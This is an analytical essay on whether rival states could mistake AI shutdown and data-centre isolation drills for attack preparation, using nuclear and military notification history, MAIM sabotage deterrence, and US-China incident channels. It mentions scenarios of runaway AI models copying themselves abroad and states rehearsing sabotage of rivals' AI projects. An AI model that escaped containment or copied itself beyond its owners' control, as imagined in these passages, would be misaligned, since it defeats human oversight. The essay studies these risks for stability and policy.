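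The rules have since lost most of their force where they are most needed. Russia suspended its participation in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and made this permanent after invading Ukraine. In 2023 a Russian diplomat told TASS that other countries had broken their obligations and that Ukraine's military might use any information Russia shared. Most other members still follow the Vienna Document, and *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes that states draw on it for military uses of AI. Unannounced exercises continue, however. In October 2026 Belarus held one near its border with Poland (Pozirk, *Belarus hosts several exercises, including surprise drill near border with Poland*, 2026).

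### Missile launches and the Norwegian rocket

Notice of a missile launch has to be more precise than notice of an exercise, because a long-range missile can reach its target in about half an hour. A 1988 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile test, including the launch area and where the missile would land. In 2005, India and Pakistan agreed to give each other three days' notice. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement with more than 130 members, also covers rockets that launch satellites.

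These agreements have lasted better than the rules on exercises. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it promised to keep giving notice under the 1988 agreement. Neither country wants the other to mistake a test for an attack, and the notices reveal little that the other side's sensors wouldn't pick up anyway.

The 1988 agreement didn't apply to Norway, which launched a large research rocket on 25 January 1995. Its foreign ministry had notified the embassies in Oslo by letter on 21 December 1994. The letter named the rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, and listed where each stage should fall, but it allowed for a launch on any of 27 mornings. It asked diplomats to inform their governments and said no reply was necessary, so Norway had no way of knowing whether the warning had reached the right people.

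The Nuclear Museum says that Russian radar crews never received the warning, most likely because of a bureaucratic error. Alternatively, officials may have filed the letter without noticing that this rocket was much larger than the 600 or so that Norway had already launched from the site. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station, in north-western Russia, saw an unexpected rocket climbing towards an altitude of about 1,500 kilometres. It looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear attack, but the rocket flew north and fell into the sea.

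Sources disagree about how close this came to war. EUCOM, the US military's European command, says in a history of the incident that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. The BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Peter Pry, a military adviser, stressed that no leader had opened such a briefcase before in response to a seemingly real threat. Pavel Podvig, a disarmament researcher at the UN, is more sceptical.

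The alarmed accounts are probably exaggerated. The open briefcase shows that Yeltsin could have ordered an attack, but not that he was about to. A single rocket would also have been a strange way to start a nuclear war, although Russian officers could have feared that it was meant to blind their radars before a larger strike. Even so, a lost letter should not leave a president having to decide whether to order a nuclear attack.

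### What makes notice believable

An announcement is weak evidence that an exercise is genuine, since Egypt's newspapers announced Tahrir 41, which was cover for an attack. Early notice is better because it gives other countries time to ask questions and watch for inconsistencies, and it reduces the surprise an attacker needs. Egypt announced its exercise only days before it was due to start, whereas the Vienna Document would have required six weeks' notice.

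Notice should also be specific enough for other countries to check. If a government lists the units taking part and the day each will leave, rather than saying only that it will hold an exercise in February, its neighbours can check whether the units have left as promised. Belarus avoided giving a departure date, and the Russian troops were still there when the exercise was due to end.

Inspections are informative only if countries planning an attack are less willing to allow them than countries holding an innocent exercise. Suppose that 80 per cent of countries holding an innocent exercise would let inspectors choose where to look, but only 10 per cent of those planning an attack would. If a neighbour puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, permission lowers it to about 1 in 800 and refusal raises it to about 1 in 23. Letting inspectors visit one range chosen by the host, as Belarus did,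 is much less reassuring because an attacker can easily do the same.

The notice must also reach the people watching the sensors, which a letter to an embassy can't ensure, however early and detailed it is. Norway could have sent the Russian warning centre the exact launch time and expected path the day before, pointed out that the rocket was unusually large, and postponed the launch until someone on duty confirmed that the radar crews knew.

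The most convincing reassurance is something an attacker couldn't copy without weakening its attack. An attacker could easily hold press tours, but it would find it much harder to exercise far from the border, leave most of its ammunition and fuel at home, or send troops back on the promised day. These measures have drawbacks for honest countries too. An army that leaves its ammunition behind doesn't get to practise moving it, and inspectors may learn things that would help their own countries in a war. Graef suggests that the host could show inspectors live video from small drones, which would give them a wider view without access to sensitive sites.

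A government can give honest notice of an exercise and then decide to attack once its troops are in the field, so inspectors need to keep checking until the troops have gone home.

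## How a rival state might read an AI shutdown drill

No state is known to have mistaken an AI shutdown drill for preparation for an attack, but the military cases suggest that it could happen. In the spring of 2026, US forces reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a chatbot misidentified the materials on board. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes a source who told CNN that this "almost started a war". Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) adds that aircraft had taken off before a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment. Although this wasn't a drill, it shows that a military response can be well under way before anyone checks the evidence.

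### What another state could see

How alarming a drill looks depends mostly on who holds it and whose systems it affects.

| Drill | What a rival might see | Innocent reading | Hostile reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company switches off its own model | Failed requests, status notices, customer complaints, a change in power use | The company is checking that its off switch works. | The government wants the chips for secret work or plans to cut off foreign users. |
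| A government isolates data centres or networks | Addresses vanishing from the internet, extra guards, backup generators running | Officials are practising how to contain a runaway model. | The country is protecting its AI projects from retaliation before it attacks. |
| A government practises disabling AI systems abroad | Probing of foreign networks, cyber units training on replicas of a rival's data centre | Officials want to be able to stop a model that has copied itself to other countries. | The country is rehearsing sabotage. |

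Most company drills are too small to worry anyone. A foreign intelligence service probably won't notice 1 per cent of users moving to an older model, but it will notice a model's worldwide withdrawal. The US order that led to Anthropic's suspension in June was aimed at foreigners. If nobody had explained it, other governments could reasonably have suspected that Washington wanted the models for itself.

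Telling a rival state that a private company is running the drill may not reassure it much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Americans have similar reasons for suspicion, since leading Chinese firms must assist their government whenever it asks, according to *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

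A rival may also fear that a public pause hides secret work. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatts, 60 of them to answer customers. If the company withdraws its model and the power use stays at 100, the chips must be doing something else. They may only be doing ordinary training, since companies don't like leaving expensive chips idle. For a short drill, the company could leave them idle so that power use visibly falls. But outsiders still couldn't tell what the rest of the data centre was doing, and the company's own staff might be using the withdrawn model.

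No government is publicly known to have rehearsed isolating its AI data centres. Participants in RAND's exercises considered isolation sensible regardless of who had attacked, but a country about to launch an attack might also isolate its data centres. If a country did this during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese analysts would have to decide quickly whether it was responding to an attack or preparing one.

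There is no publicly known exercise in disabling AI systems abroad, and one would be the hardest kind of drill to explain. A government can practise on replicas to avoid touching foreign networks, but learning to disable a replica of a rival's data centre also teaches a team a good deal about how to disable the real one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from seizing control of the most powerful AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could range from covert interference to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres.

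*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the policy institute IAPS, sets out the argument in three steps. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in almost every field. Second, China will therefore sabotage the American project or threaten to. Third, the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The paper separates this prediction from the recommendation that often goes with it, that both countries should advance slowly together while the threat of sabotage remains.

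If states accepted this logic, drills would become harder to interpret. Practising how to isolate a data centre would make the site harder to sabotage over a network, so a rival might conclude that its owner was preparing to build superintelligence without interference. Practising sabotage would make the deterrent more credible, but the target couldn't easily tell whether the drill was a show of capability or preparation for a strike that week.

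Several critics of MAIM doubt that states could read each other's activity well enough. In an example from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage a suspected breakthrough, but China is actually building a national cloud service. If each side expects the other to strike as soon as it sees progress, both have a reason to strike first. The Modern War Institute questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and that sabotage might not stop a project.

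Better defences could make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, ballistic attacks would be the only deterrent left. Isolation drills would add to that resistance, even if they were meant to contain a runaway model.

In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja defend the proposal against RAND researchers who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They argue that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the country pursuing total dominance is the one acting coercively. They may be right about whether sabotage is justified, but that doesn't make a drill any easier to tell from an attack.

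Other researchers would rather make countries less vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Under these strategies, practising how to isolate and restore a data centre could be stabilising. The same drill could therefore reassure a government that believes in resilience and alarm one that relies on the threat of sabotage.

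### How much notice helps

Suppose a government thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its rival is preparing something hostile. One night, several of the rival's data centres disappear from the internet. The government would expect this in 90 per cent of hostile cases and 10 per cent of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 would be hostile, and the data centres would disappear in 18 of them. The other 980 would be innocent, and the data centres would disappear in 98 of those. The chance of hostile preparation is now 18 in 116, or about 16 per cent. Giving notice of a drill could lower that estimate, but how much depends on how often attackers would give notice too.

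Suppose also that honest countries announce 90 per cent of their drills, while attackers announce a fake drill 30 per cent of the time. The rival would then receive notice in about 88 of the 98 innocent cases and five of the 18 hostile ones, which lowers the estimate to about 6 per cent. But if attackers give notice as often as honest countries do, the estimate stays at 16 per cent.

At 6 per cent, the government's estimate is still three times what it was before the data centres went offline. Notice would bring it back down to 2 per cent only if an honest country were nine times as likely as an attacker to give it.

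When countries usually give notice, silence also becomes more alarming. With the same numbers, a government that sees the signs but receives no notice should raise its estimate to about 56 per cent. If a notice were lost, as Norway's was in 1995, the drill would then cause more alarm than if countries never gave notice.

Frequent drills would make the signs less worrying. If data centres went offline in half of all innocent cases, the signs would raise the rival's estimate of the chance of an attack to only about 3.5 per cent, even without advance notice of the drill. But frequent drills would also give an attacker better cover, as Egypt's repeated exercises did in 1973.

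Patell and Guest explain why a promise not to use powerful AI against other countries is unconvincing if it requires no sacrifice and so much is at stake. An aggressive country can make such a promise, wait until it has a decisive advantage, and then break it. Their argument is about promises, but announcing a drill has the same weakness if an attacker could do it without giving anything up.

### China's emergency system for AI

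A Chinese AI drill might look more like a state operation than an American drill would, because China is extending its national emergency system to AI. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Five months later, TC260, a national standards committee, issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the guidelines follow the four phases in China's Emergency Response Law: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. The guidelines sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies automatically monitor prompts and answers in real time. After an emergency, companies are supposed to assess how they responded.

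Zhang and colleagues, however, consider the system's measures for preventing catastrophes underdeveloped, since current rules mostly deal with harmful content and security. TC260's separate AI safety framework covers loss of control, but it isn't binding. It is also unclear whether anyone has used the emergency guidelines to rehearse withdrawing an advanced model.

Foreign analysts could still use the guidelines to interpret a drill. If China announced that a company would practise the response phase of an incident at a stated level, analysts could compare what they saw with what the guidelines prescribe. The United States has no single national scale that Chinese analysts could use in the same way. A table matching American and Chinese severity levels would take little work to produce and would also help during real incidents.

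### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

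Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without any. In September both governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

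Huxiu reported that at the end of September the channel was still only a concept. The two sides hadn't settled who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security, or whether one country could set the threshold alone. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up direct alerts for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

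Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) don't mention the incident channel. The agreement is welcome, but it wouldn't prevent every misunderstanding. People were involved when US forces prepared to intercept the Chinese ship, but aircraft still took off before anyone rejected the chatbot's report.

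It is therefore uncertain whether either country could alert the other today. Even when the channel works, it may not be used to give notice of drills, because both governments describe it as a channel for incidents. They could fix this by expanding its purpose to include drills when their leaders meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Drafts, hotlines and shared exercises

An AI incident could leave little time for diplomacy. American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). RAND's participants had more time than that to discuss their response, but they couldn't settle on one without deciding who was responsible.

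Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before they are needed. It cites an amendment on refrigerant gases that the United States had fully drafted years before countries adopted a version of it in Kigali in 2016. For AI drills, the draft could be a one-page form giving the place, start and end times, expected effects and a duty officer's phone number. The two governments could agree on the form now and leave harder questions, such as inspections, for later. Chatham House acknowledges that governments may not use a prepared draft in a crisis.

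States can test a hotline fully without harming anyone. Once a month, at an unannounced hour, an officer in Washington could send Beijing a message clearly marked as an exercise and time the reply, and Beijing could do the same. The message should require an answer from someone who can reach the analysts watching the other country's networks. These tests would show whether a warning arrives, but not whether anyone would believe it.

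A country could also launch an attack itself and use the hotline to blame a rogue model. A warning should therefore include information the other country can act on, such as the network addresses the model is operating from. That country can then block the addresses even if it doubts the explanation.

The two governments haven't announced a joint exercise on an AI incident. Multinational exercises with an AI scenario still seem uncommon, judging by Qiao and colleagues' ratings. Chatham House suggests scenario exercises and rapid-response teams, but it considers the teams most feasible to start among allied countries. Allies can help each other restore systems, but an exercise among allies doesn't show how a rival would read their drill.

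Washington and Beijing could test how each would read a shutdown drill by giving officials from both countries the same invented evidence, such as an outage log and a record of a data centre's power use. Each group would separately estimate the chance of an attack, then explain its answer to the other. If the Americans said 5 per cent and the Chinese said 40, the two groups could work out which piece of evidence caused the difference. Officials might hide their real reasoning to protect intelligence methods, so researchers could try the exercise first with retired officials. The governments should also agree on who attends, to avoid repeating the mismatch between delegations in Geneva.

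Observers would provide stronger evidence than notice alone. If honest countries were eight times as likely as attackers to admit observers, whether or not they had given notice, admitting them would lower the 6 per cent estimate to less than 1 per cent. The observers would need to monitor more than one server room, for example by tracking the whole site's power use before, during and after the drill.

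### Does notice reveal weaknesses?

A company or government has good reasons not to tell a rival about its drills. Notice of a drill might reveal when engineers will be busy, which data centre lacks a backup or how long a model takes to restart. A spy could watch the drill to learn these details, and a government planning sabotage could strike that day.

A notice should tell the rival which site will go offline and when it should return, but it can leave out which commands staff will use and what faults they find. Customers and network engineers will notice a large shutdown anyway, so announcing it a day earlier reveals little more. Announcing a drill is riskier if it weakens the site's defences. Planners should run that kind of drill on an isolated copy of the system rather than tell a rival when the real site will be vulnerable.

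The governments should also require notice only for drills that another state could plausibly misread. A company withdrawing a model from 1 per cent of users doesn't need to notify the Chinese government. The threshold could be disconnecting an entire data centre or withdrawing a major model in several countries at once. The governments should count related drills together, so that nobody can avoid the rule by splitting one exercise into smaller ones.

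A confidential channel would also let companies keep drills secret from their staff. The company could tell its own government, which would tell the rival's duty officers. Someone might still leak the date, and American politicians might object to telling Beijing before telling American customers. Sending the notice only a day ahead would make a leak less likely, but the government would have to defend the policy publicly before the first drill.
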